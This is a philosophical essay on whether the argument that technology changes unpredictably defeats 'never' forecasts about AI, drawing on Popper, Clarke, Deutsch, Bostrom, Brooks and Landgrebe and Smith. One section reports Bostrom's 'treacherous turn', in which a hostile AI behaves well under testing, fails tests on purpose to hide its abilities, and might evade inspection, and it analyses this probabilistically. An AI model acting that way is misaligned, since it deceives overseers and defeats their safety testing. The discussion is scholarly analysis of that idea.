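# Whether future technological change means that no long-run AI outcome can be ruled out

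## What the "never say never" reply claims

The "never say never" reply is that technology changes too fast, and too unpredictably, for anyone to say "never". It is a common answer to every kind of negative forecast about artificial intelligence (AI). A negative forecast is a prediction that something will not happen, either by a stated date or ever. Some people predict that machines will never match human thought, others that nobody will ever make powerful AI safe.

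Two columns from early 2016 show the "never say never" reply in use. Luciano Floridi, then a professor of philosophy at Oxford, argued in the Financial Times that computers have no understanding and that existing "smart" devices are not a step towards full AI (*Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, 2016). His robot vacuum cleaner would clean better and better, he wrote, "but it will never book a holiday for itself with my credit card". A week later, *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016), in The Next Web, replied that the fact that something has not happened yet "doesn't rule out the chance that it will".

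### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reply has five steps:

1. Technology changes in ways that nobody foresees.
2. So the outcome in question may become possible.
3. So the outcome has some probability.
4. So nobody may rule it out.
5. So it deserves attention or action.

People often leave the fifth step unstated, but the column on The Next Web contains all five, in a different order. Its writer appeals to "unknown unknowns" that could enable a self-conscious machine, speaks of the "chance" that this will happen, and denies that Floridi is entitled to rule it out. The writer makes the practical step by citing Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who helped found a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge and gave his reason as "I care about my children".

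Each "so" needs a further premise. Step 2 follows from step 1 only if the unforeseen changes include the particular change that the outcome requires. Step 3 turns a possibility into a number, but step 2 gives no basis for how large that number should be. Step 5 depends on what is at stake and on the drawbacks of taking a precaution. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls an inference from bare possibility to a practical conclusion a "mere possibility argument" and has proposed tests for when such an inference is sound.

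Step 4 depends on what "rule out" means. It can mean treating an outcome as certain not to happen, or treating it as too improbable to affect any decision at hand. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (Gyenis 2025) gives an example of the difference. Quantum mechanics assigns a probability above zero to a person asleep in bed levitating above it two seconds later, but the probability is so small that no such event would occur in the whole history of the universe. Nobody can rule out the levitation in the first sense, but everybody rightly does in the second. So a person can accept steps 1 to 3, agree that an outcome is not strictly excluded, and still ignore it.

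The same column also cites Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is a separate argument, and it is in tension with the first, because someone who appeals to unknown unknowns admits to not seeing what is coming and so is poorly placed to predict it from a trend. A trend is at least evidence that critics can examine, as Floridi did when he objected that Moore's Law measures computing power, not intelligence. The "never say never" reply in its pure form offers no evidence about the outcome, so people can use it against any negative forecast.

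### Four kinds of possibility

"Possible" in step 2 can mean at least four things. Take an AI system in a data centre on Earth that steers a vehicle on Mars and reacts to every obstacle within one second.

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. The Mars driver is logically possible because its description is coherent. Something is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it. The Mars driver is physically impossible because a signal travelling at the speed of light takes at least three minutes to reach Earth from Mars, and a command takes at least as long to go back. Something is technically feasible if people could build it with knowledge and resources they have or could obtain. Since the Mars driver is physically impossible, it is also technically infeasible. Something is epistemically possible for a person if nothing that person knows rules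 it out. The Mars driver is epistemically possible for somebody who has no idea how far away Mars is, but not for a spacecraft engineer.

A small difference in the description changes the verdict. If the computer is inside the vehicle, the delay disappears and only engineering questions remain.

In ordinary speech, people use "cannot" for different kinds of impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) contrasts two examples: nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature, and nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has yet built planes that fast. New technology could remove the second obstacle but not the first, unless physicists have the law wrong. Physicists do not have a final list of the laws, so Gyenis defines physical possibility relative to a theory: a possible world is physically possible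 according to a theory if it is consistent with that theory's laws. In practice, calling something "physically impossible" means that the best current theories exclude it.

Epistemic possibility concerns what a person's information does not rule out, so it does not fit neatly inside the other three. Before Alan Turing's work of 1936, mathematicians could not rule out a program that determines, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop. Turing proved that such a program is logically impossible, though it had been epistemically possible for mathematicians until then. More is epistemically possible for a person who knows less, which matters for step 2. The premise that nobody foresees technological change supports the claim "for all we know, this could happen", but listeners can easily mistake this for the stronger claim that engineers could really build the thing.

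Disputes over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, often depend on which kind of possibility is meant. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023) examined Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's case against AGI and concluded that they had shown it to be practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, but not logically impossible. If he is right, the "never say never" reply can still be made against their argument, because mathematical techniques change.

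### Floridi's complaint about "could"

Floridi's *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), an essay in the magazine Aeon, criticises the slide from one sense of "possible" to another. He attributes it to people he calls Singularitarians, who expect a machine far more intelligent than any human and fear that it will dominate humanity. When challenged for evidence, they may ask whether such a machine could develop. Floridi grants that it could, but he argues, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Philosophy doesn't do nuance* (2017), that this is "mere logical possibility". He says that relying on it is a trick, because it blurs the difference between "I could be sick tomorrow", said by someone who already feels unwell, and "I could be a butterfly that dreams it's a human being". His *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015) gives the example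 of an unknown relative who has just died and left you $10 million, which is also logically possible, but not a reason to budget for the money.

The two "coulds" differ in the evidence behind them. Feeling unwell today is a reason to expect illness tomorrow, but no comparable evidence supports the butterfly claim. Under the philosopher of science John Norton's definition, which Gyenis sets out, a claim is empirically possible only if existing evidence positively supports it. Being free of contradiction or consistent with the laws of physics is not enough.

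Floridi's complaint correctly shows that "could" alone gives no reason to think an outcome likely. It does not show that the outcome is unlikely, and the butterfly comparison assumes that advanced AI is similarly implausible. To support that assumption, he needs a separate premise, and he argues that nobody has any idea how to begin engineering true AI, not least because people understand so little about their own brains. This described the state of knowledge in 2016, and someone who uses the "never say never" reply can fairly answer that such knowledge changes. Floridi stops short of calling true AI impossible. He calls it "not logically impossible, but it is utterly implausible", and he is nearly as hard on the "AItheists", who think they can prove that no computer will ever think. He and those who use the reply therefore agree that true AI is logically possible but disagree about the evidence.

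### Capability, outcome and horizon

Negative forecasts also differ in whether they are about a capability, which is what an AI system can do, or an outcome, which is what happens in the world and depends partly on what people choose. "AI will never draft a sound legal judgment" is about a capability, while "AI will never replace judges" is about an outcome, since a parliament could keep human judges however good the machines became.

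Great capability does not guarantee the outcome. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". In *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) reads this as a reminder that even superintelligent AI cannot bypass physical bottlenecks. An outcome can also arrive without the capability people associate with it. The computer scientist Peter Denning, whose book *Turing's Mistake* is the subject of InternetUA's *ШІ ніколи не стане людиною* (2026), thinks machines will never acquire tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people cannot put into words. He still fears chaos from autonomous machines of low intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines will never rule the world because there will be no AGI, but this follows only if nothing short of AGI could lead to machine rule.

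The distinction between capabilities and outcomes also weakens the "never say never" reply. New technology changes capabilities directly, but it changes outcomes only through costs, laws and decisions. A person who applies the reply to an outcome therefore needs the extra, though plausible, assumption that human behaviour will also change in unforeseen ways.

Then there is the horizon, the period that a forecast covers. "Never" implies "not by 2050", while "not by 2050" does not imply "never". It follows that nobody can consistently give "never" a higher probability than "not by 2050":

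P(X never happens) ≤ P(X does not happen by 2050)

Writers often leave it vague what period they mean. Floridi says "never" of his vacuum cleaner, but says only that no AI Godzilla "is about to" enslave anybody, and that humans will remain the problem "for the foreseeable future". His critic on The Next Web agrees that society is in no imminent danger and argues about "forever". In January 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that he saw no researchers with "any reasonable ability to create god AI". TechRadar's *Don't be a doomer* reports that he expected no such system in the near future, and its headline presents this as a reason for everybody to relax. But a person could accept everything Huang said and still expect the system in thirty years. The "never say never" reply is a good answer to somebody who treats "not soon" as "never". It is much weaker against a forecast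 for the next two years, because the unforeseen change would have to arrive and take effect in that time.

### Why "never" and "some day" face different tests

"X will never happen" and "X will happen some day" are exact opposites: if one is true, the other is false. Yet no observer can test them in the same way. Write X(t) for "X happens at time t". Then the two claims are:

- Never: for every future time t, not X(t).
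- Some day: there is a future time t such that X(t).

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, considers statements of these two forms when they have no limits in space or time. One observed case refutes the first and verifies the second. No observation can verify the first or refute the second, because nobody can search all of space and time to establish that a thing does not exist and never will. Popper calls such statements "unilaterally decidable", meaning that experience can settle each of them in only one direction. Adding a date to the statement removes this difficulty because the search then has an end.

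| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| X will never happen | No observation | One occurrence |
| X will happen some day | One occurrence | No observation |
| X will not happen by the end of 2050 | The end of 2050 without an occurrence | One occurrence before then |
| X will happen by the end of 2050 | One occurrence before then | The end of 2050 without an occurrence |

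Scoring open-ended forecasts gives a lopsided result. Suppose that 100 people each name a different thing that AI will never do, another 100 people predict that AI will do those same things some day, and 20 of those things have happened so far. The scorer can mark 20 "never" forecasts wrong and 20 "some day" forecasts right, but must leave the other 80 in each group open. The "never" group then appears to have failed every time, and the "some day" group appears to have a perfect record. The same pattern would appear if only two of the things had happened, so it does not show which group judged better.

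Scoring a forecast also requires agreement on what would count as the event happening. Read literally, Floridi's forecast is about one vacuum cleaner and is very safe. Many readers probably took it as a forecast about machines in general, which a travel-booking program on a laptop might prove wrong.

On Popper's account, the person who says "never" takes the greater risk. He compares laws of nature to prohibitions. The conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, so one working machine would refute it. No observation could refute an isolated "there is" statement, and Popper classes it as metaphysical. A mistaken "never" can therefore be exposed, while a mistaken "some day" can survive indefinitely, but this does not make "never" more likely to be true. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related point about AGI in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.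 If an imagined technology is far enough from anything people understand today, nobody knows its limits, and any claim about it is "no longer falsifiable".

A "some day" claim can become testable if it is part of a theory with more specific predictions. Popper's example is hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists searched for it in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory, and they could then look for those properties. Similarly, a forecaster who specifies how AGI will arrive, and what should be visible along the way, gives critics something to check. A "never" claim needs support from a law or a proof that excludes the outcome, because years without an occurrence cannot establish it.

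### A reply that serves every side

The five steps apply equally to good and bad outcomes. The reply to "AI will never threaten humanity" is that it might, because technology changes unpredictably. The reply to "nobody can ever make AI safe" is that some method nobody has thought of might do it. According to InternetUA, Denning holds both that machine learning cannot reach human common sense and that reliable alignment, the matching of an AI system's goals to human intentions, is impossible. Anyone who dismisses the first claim with "never say never" has to accept the same dismissal of the second.

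Step 5 then leads to opposite practical conclusions: to guard against a danger in the first case, and to be hopeful and perhaps continue development in the second. A premise that supports both equally gives no reason to prefer either.

Unforeseen change can also stop a technology's advance. Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, recalls that steam power, in use at scale from 1712, transformed mining, factories, shipping and railways, and from 1884 drove the turbines that generate electricity. Around 1900 it stopped being the best answer to new problems. Petrol engines beat steam in cars, and steam was no use for aeroplanes. Brooks thinks that neural networks and reinforcement learning, the methods behind AI's current successes, may likewise stop producing advances, and says that nobody knows when. The "never say never" reply therefore applies as much to someone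 who forecasts that AI progress will never stall as it did to Floridi.

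## Does unforeseeable change make every outcome possible?

The "never say never" reply rests on the premise that technology changes in ways nobody foresees, which few people dispute. The philosopher Karl Popper defended a version of this premise with a logical argument, and the science writer Arthur C. Clarke defended it with historical examples. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have proposed stronger principles, that people could achieve, or eventually will achieve, whatever the laws of nature allow. But none of these writers thought everything is possible, and their arguments support the reply less than they seem to.

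### Why nobody can foresee discoveries

Popper's argument appears in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, his book against theories that claim to have found the laws by which history must unfold. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets it out in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
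3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, the search for laws of historical development, fails.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper defends it briefly by saying that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". A doctor in 1900 who could have explained how penicillin kills bacteria would already have known about antibiotics, and so would have had nothing left to predict. McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who expected mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population.

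Popper's argument counts as much against a confident "will" as against a confident "never". Suppose that some AI outcome depends on a discovery that nobody has made. Anyone who predicts that the outcome will happen, or that it never will, is assuming an answer to whether someone will make the discovery. If Popper is right, nobody can know that answer by scientific methods. His main targets were people who said "will", such as Karl Marx, who predicted that capitalism would collapse into socialism. McDonough points out that Marx's theory left out the knowledge added by his own books, which capitalists could read and use to prevent a revolution by changing their practices.

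Popper's conclusion is also narrower than it first appears. He accepted that economists can predict what will happen under precisely specified conditions. His short defence does not rule out predicting *that* a discovery will come, since a person can have good reason to expect a solution without having it. Chemists, for example, expected to find element 72 before anyone had. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) describes a traveller whose position is hard to predict after one hour but easy to predict after five, when she will have reached her destination. Similarly, someone might foresee where a technology will end up without foreseeing how it will get there.

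Popper's argument also does not apply to some "never" claims, because they do not depend on a guess about future research. For instance, the claim that no computer on Earth will ever steer a vehicle on Mars with one-second reactions is based on the speed of light.

Clarke (1962) reached the premise by studying experts who had wrongly declared things impossible. *Hazards of Prophecy* distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they support, as when the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued against aeroplanes although the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a "failure of imagination", the forecaster does not allow for decisive facts that are still undiscovered, as when the philosopher Auguste Comte declared the chemistry of the stars unknowable before astronomers could study it with the spectroscope.

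Failures of nerve and failures of imagination call for different answers. If a sceptic about AI has had a failure of nerve, the best answer is to point out the known facts the sceptic has ignored, which is a much better argument than "never say never". The sceptic's critic has nothing specific to point to only if the failure is one of imagination. Clarke drew the cautious lesson from such failures that things impossible with any foreseeable technique "may prove to be easy" after a breakthrough, and the examples don't support a stronger conclusion.

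Clarke's first law makes a bolder claim, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is "almost certainly right", and one who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". The law can't be applied literally, because distinguished elderly physicists agree that perpetual motion machines are impossible, and their agreement doesn't make such machines very probably possible. Clarke himself called perpetual motion a "wild-and-woolly dream" and contrasted it with the electric light bulb, which experts had mocked. A sensible reading of the law is that an expert's bare word is weak evidence of impossibility, and discounting it doesn't provide evidence for the outcome.

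Another of Clarke's exercises gives a reason not to infer from unforeseen change that every outcome is possible. In a later edition of his book, long passages of which are reproduced in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025), Clarke made two lists of sixteen entries each. The "Unexpected" list contains discoveries and inventions that, as far as he knew, nobody had foreseen much in advance, such as X-rays, nuclear energy, transistors and lasers. The "Expected" list contains ideas that people had talked about for hundreds or thousands of years. It includes flying machines, submarines and spaceships, but also telepathy, levitation, immortality and communication with the dead. Clarke wrote that some of these had been achieved, that others would be, and that others might be impossible, and he asked which were which.

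The "never say never" reply always concerns an outcome that somebody has already described, so the outcome belongs with the "Expected" ideas. The surprises in the other list show that technology changes unpredictably, but most of them gave people things nobody had asked for. The invention of lasers, for example, did not bring anyone closer to speaking with the dead. An unforeseen discovery sometimes does deliver exactly what an expert had ruled out, as the spectroscope did. But anyone who uses the reply needs some reason to think the disputed outcome is more like the flying machine than telepathy, and the fact that technology changes unpredictably doesn't provide one.

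### What the laws of nature leave open

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that any physical transformation is either impossible because laws of nature forbid it or "achievable, given the right knowledge" (quoted in Eliason, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*). If this is right, the lack of a known method never shows that something is impossible.

*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) argues that anything the laws of nature permit could be achieved with the right knowledge. It describes physics in terms of tasks, which are specified transformations of physical things, such as turning hydrogen into gold. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) defines a task as possible if there is no finite limit on how accurately and reliably something could perform it. Suppose that no law forbids a task but some obstacle stands in the way. If the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or wealth,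 which Deutsch calls "parochial", the task is still possible. If the obstacle would remain whatever anybody learned, then the statement that it must remain would itself express a law of nature, which contradicts the assumption that no law forbids the task.

The blog post *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the worry that Deutsch's claim is just the tautology that if people know how to solve a problem, they know how to solve it. It answers that Deutsch means that only the laws of physics limit what knowledge can achieve. That claim is substantial, but the argument reaches it by counting every permanent obstacle as a law, which makes it harder to establish that no law forbids an outcome. Someone who knows of no law against an AI outcome cannot conclude that it is possible in Deutsch's sense, because there may be a permanent obstacle that nobody has discovered yet.

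Deutsch's own example shows how much depends on the details. Take the task of turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into at least a mass *M* of gold, using no more than an amount of energy *E*. With *c* as the speed of light, relativity makes the task impossible whenever

E < (M − m)c²

A particle accelerator could in principle make gold from hydrogen, given far more energy than this. Whether people can make gold from hydrogen therefore depends on the quantities assumed. Claims about what AI could do "in principle" often leave out the equivalent information, such as how much energy, time or data the system would have.

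Deutsch also holds that the laws of physics forbid most conceivable transformations of one physical object into another. So being able to imagine something is no reason to presume it is possible.

The laws of physics could themselves turn out to be wrong, and physicists have given up principles they once trusted. Experiments on beta decay, a form of radioactivity, led them to abandon parity invariance, the principle that the laws of nature are the same in a mirror image. But the conservation of energy survived an earlier challenge. In the 1920s, energy seemed to go missing in beta decay. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that unknown particles were carrying it away, and his guess soon explained other observations too. Deutsch concludes that "perhaps energy is not conserved" is a research proposal, not a scientific theory, because it explains nothing. By this standard, setting aside a well-tested law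 requires a better explanation, and the general point that science changes does not provide one.

Deutsch's standard applies to both sides of a dispute. He observes that arguments over whether people could build things like fusion reactors or quantum computers have mostly rested on intuition. He writes that a valid argument that something is impossible must ultimately rely on a law of nature, and that a valid argument that it is possible must also appeal to some principle when nobody knows how to build it. One principle he proposes bears on AI, namely that a computer that can simulate any physical system is physically possible. If he is right, and if a brain is a physical system, then a computer could simulate a brain. That would be a real argument that one AI capability is possible. It does not depend on technology being unpredictable, and critics can challenge it on its merits.

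### From "possible" to "will happen"

A possible outcome may still never happen. Deutsch accepts that a possible task may never be performed, and that this would be an accident of history rather than a contradiction of his principle. Someone could therefore agree with him that a particular AI system is possible and consistently predict that nobody will ever build it.

Clarke tried to close this gap by claiming that people will achieve anything theoretically possible, whatever the technical difficulties, if they want it enough. Bostrom's more careful version, the technological completion conjecture, is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

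Bostrom argues that the path research takes in the short term does not determine where it ends up. Even if funders neglect a technology for decades, general progress in instruments and understanding may open an indirect route to the same capability, or make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In that case, funding choices affect when the capability arrives, but not whether it does.

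The conjecture starts from physical possibility, as Deutsch's principle does, so somebody first has to establish that the technology is possible. Bostrom points to a method that the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science", in which researchers use computer simulation and derivations from established physics to study systems that nobody can yet build. Bostrom admits that this will not always give a definite answer. But it yields evidence about a particular technology, unlike a general appeal to unforeseen change.

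He also names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. The conjecture does not apply if research effectively ceases.

There is evidence that people sometimes decline a technology that promises them a great deal. The research group AI Impacts collects cases of what it calls "resisted technological temptations", in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them, such as risks to distant people. One case is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the Earth's climate, for example by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*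 estimates the value at stake at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of this century. It lists large countries and global organisations as having held back since either 1974 or 2006. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

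The geoengineering case shows that a large incentive does not guarantee a technology's development within a few decades, but not that the technology will never be developed. By Bostrom's reasoning, restraint may get harder as a technology becomes cheaper, because more people can pursue it and all of them have to keep refusing. A forecast that people will never allow some AI outcome is therefore more plausible if the outcome requires many governments or companies to cooperate than if one small group could bring it about alone.

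The conjecture also covers only capabilities, not outcomes. Bostrom writes that gaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all.

### Technology imagined without limits

Rodney Brooks objects to such arguments for a different reason. If nobody knows how a future technology will work, people can credit it with any power they like. To illustrate this in MIT Technology Review, he imagines a time machine bringing Isaac Newton from the late seventeenth century to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, where somebody hands him an iPhone. The phone glows with vivid colours, plays church music he knows, and shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. It also takes photographs, does sums at enormous speed and lets him talk to people far away.

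Newton founded much of modern optics, but he would not understand how the phone works, so he would not know what it cannot do. He would probably not guess that it needs recharging, since a prism works forever. He never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy, so he might wonder whether a thing that makes light without fire could also turn lead into gold. Brooks bases the example on another of Clarke's laws, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He thinks that many people are in Newton's position when they think about AGI. When he doubts their claims, they tell him that he does not understand how powerful AGI will be, and he replies that this is not an argument.

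A claim of this kind becomes unfalsifiable when nobody specifies the AI's abilities. If a critic names an obstacle, such as the time that laboratory experiments take, a believer can answer that a superintelligent machine would find a way round it, and can give the same answer to any other obstacle. Hopeful predictions can be unfalsifiable in the same way, for instance when somebody answers every doubt about whether AI will cure all disease by saying that it will be clever enough.

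In an interview published by Econlib (2018), the economist Russ Roberts compared this picture of AI to a medieval view of God, who by definition can do anything. But when Brooks complained that his opponents always fall back on a power greater than he can imagine, Roberts replied, "But, they could be right." Brooks answered that everything people have developed so far has limits. This is true, but a machine can have limits and still be able to do the thing in dispute. An iPhone cannot make gold, yet it can do many things that Newton would have thought absurd. To rule out a particular ability, Brooks would need to show that AI's limits exclude it.

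John Danaher (2015) develops the comparison with religion in detail in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, though he sympathises with people who worry about AI. Many philosophers argue that God does not exist because some suffering seems to serve no greater good. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little about possible goods to infer that such suffering really serves none, and that God might have reasons beyond human understanding.

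Danaher finds the same kind of argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Critics of Bostrom's warnings suggest testing an advanced AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom replies that a sufficiently intelligent hostile AI would behave well during the tests and turn on people once they could no longer stop it, which he calls a "treacherous turn". The AI might also fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities. Danaher argues that believers in both debates appeal to a mind people cannot fathom in order to block the inference from how things seem to how they are.

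This argument may have implications that are hard to accept. Critics of sceptical theism imagine a theist who finds a badly injured child in the woods. For all the theist knows, the child's suffering serves some greater good, so the theist seems to have no basis for deciding whether to help. Similarly, if the possibility of a treacherous turn defeats all evidence of safety, people would have to suspect any AI system that seems harmless, or even stupid, of concealing its intelligence. Danaher's examples include Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson.

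Danaher sees two possible responses. One is to call this result absurd, drop the sweeping form of the treacherous turn, and trust the cautious testing that has worked in the past. The other is to take the result seriously, in which case people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and should shut down AI research altogether. Danaher does not choose between them, but says the debate needs to settle its "modal standard", meaning how outlandish a possibility may be before people stop giving it weight.

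His comparison fits some versions of Bostrom's argument better than others, and a little probability theory shows which. After an AI passes a test, the odds that it is hostile are

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass if hostile) / P(pass if friendly)

If a hostile AI and a friendly one would both be certain to pass, the fraction equals 1 and passing leaves the odds of hostility unchanged. Any case for worry then has to come from other evidence. Suppose instead that a hostile AI has a 10% chance of failing each test, that the tests are independent, and that a friendly AI always passes. After ten passes, an initial 10% probability of hostility should fall to just under 4%. Good behaviour is therefore some evidence against hostility unless the hostile AI's disguise is perfect.

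Researchers can investigate whether a real system could disguise itself that well. Bostrom also gives a specific reason to expect deception, so the treacherous turn is more than a bare possibility. A hostile AI that wants to be released would gain by seeming friendly. His argument comes closest to sceptical theism where he suggests that a clever enough AI could also defeat inspection of its code and internal workings, because it is then hard to say what evidence of safety would be enough.

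### Uncertainty is not belief

People who reply "never say never" have a good answer to both Brooks and Danaher. They can say that neither they nor the people who say "never" know where AI's limits are. That is a reason to be uncertain, and being uncertain does not require faith in an AI without limits.

This answer largely succeeds against Brooks, as long as its claim stays that modest. Newton might have overestimated the phone in his hand by expecting it to make gold, but before seeing it he might also have sworn that no object of that size could contain his book and play music. If Brooks is right that the properties of AGI are "completely unknown", then nobody can rule out any particular ability unless a law of nature or a proof excludes it. But the answer does not support the people Brooks was arguing with, who had gone from "nobody knows its limits" to "it will overcome this obstacle".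 That is a positive claim and needs positive evidence.

This answer only partly addresses Danaher's worry. Uncertainty is reasonable when evidence is missing, but it has to shrink when evidence arrives. Someone who claims only to be unsure whether an AI is dangerous, but treats every alarming result as confirmation and every reassuring one as a possible trick, already holds a belief and is protecting it. The same is true of an optimist who says that some undiscovered method might make AI safe and learns nothing as one method after another fails.

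One way to test whether someone is really uncertain about an outcome is to ask what observation would make it seem less likely. They should be able to name one, even if it would be expensive or slow to obtain. If they answer that nothing could ever count against the outcome because technology is too unpredictable, they are making a confident forecast about what people will never find out, and Popper's argument applies to that forecast too.

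## Arguments that some AI outcomes are impossible

Whether a future discovery could overturn a forecast that AI will never do something depends on the grounds for the forecast. It may rest on a mathematical proof, or only on engineers' repeated failures. The table ranks four common grounds, starting with the hardest to overturn.

| Ground | Example | What would overturn the forecast |
|---|---|---|
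| Logical proof | No program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop | Nothing, if the proof is sound and the case meets its assumptions |
| Law of nature | No computer on Earth can steer a vehicle on Mars with one-second reactions | A better theory of physics, which must also explain why the old law worked so well |
| No known method | Nobody can get more energy out of controlled nuclear fusion than goes in | An invention |
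| Repeated failure | Engineers have tried for decades to give machines common sense, so they never will | One success |

The fusion example comes from *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022), which calls fusion "technically impossible", meaning impossible with present technology. In December 2022, four months after the book came out, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. The lasers drew far more energy from the electricity grid than the fusion released, so the facility as a whole still used more energy than it produced, but the result shows how quickly a claim about present methods can become outdated.

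Repeated failure is the weakest of these arguments because the failed attempts may all share a mistake that the next one avoids. The argument is stronger when the attempts were varied.

"Never say never" is a good answer to a forecast that rests on either of the two lower grounds, but not to a proof. AI sceptics therefore have a reason to claim a proof, but few have one. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy sorted well-known arguments that language models have built-in limits. Some sceptics hold that no computer could produce human-level language, others that the computation would take impossibly long, and others that models could not learn the skill from any realistic amount of data. He found that many arguments that seem to be about something deeper depend on the claim about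 learning. Even the arguments he could state mathematically were far from proofs.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the strongest kind of impossibility claim. They say that AGI is impossible mainly in the mathematical sense, and give as an example the halting problem, Turing's question of whether a program will ever stop. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) gives the time frame as "not by 2025, not ever". The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the core argument and applies it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

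They count an AI as AGI if its intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as humans do. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. AGI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system, roughly the brain and the rest of the nervous system, in software.
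3. Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true.

One premise is that the brain is a complex system. The two authors contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which follow strict rules that let engineers predict their behaviour almost exactly. A complex system takes in energy from outside, depends heavily on its context, and behaves chaotically, so tiny differences soon become large ones. Its parts also change how they interact, which makes averages of its past behaviour a poor guide to its future. Brains plausibly fit this description, and Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, is willing to accept that they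 do. But he points out that AI researchers want to reproduce cognition, not the organ that produces it in humans.

Landgrebe and Smith use turbulence as one of their main examples of complexity, and Rapaport asks what it has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith answer that blood flows turbulently through the vessels that supply the neurons, and that the brain's electrical activity also has turbulent features. This is a reason to call the brain turbulent, but not to think that intelligence depends on the details of the turbulence. The air that cools a computer is also turbulent, but we can predict a program's output without modeling the air.

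The premise that nobody can model a complex system adequately carries most of the weight. Landgrebe and Smith survey the available mathematical methods and argue that all of them fail. Two papers by Andrei Kolmogorov in 1941 raised hopes of a mathematical understanding of turbulence, they write, but researchers later gave those hopes up. They add that the leading textbook of neuroscience has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics. They also argue that any approximation will drift away from the real system exponentially. If a model starts with a small error e₀, its error after time t is roughly

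e(t) = e₀ × exp(λt)

where λ is a positive number that measures how chaotic the system is. Halving the initial error then extends the period of useful prediction by only (ln 2)/λ, however accurate the model already was.

This is an obstacle to predicting what one particular brain will do next week, but building an intelligent machine does not require that prediction. Two exact copies of a person, placed in slightly different rooms, would soon think different thoughts, and both would still be intelligent. Rapaport makes a related point when he asks whose brain the model is supposed to match. Human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within it.

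He also notices that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to predict it reliably. On that definition, the modelling premise is trivially true, but they cannot call the brain complex until they show that nobody could model it that well. If "complex" only means having properties such as chaos, the brain easily qualifies, but they need to prove the modelling premise.

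The remaining claim is that engineers need such a model. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a system, which means getting the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which also requires going through the same internal steps. The argument works only if emulation is the only way to build AGI. Rapaport compares it to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

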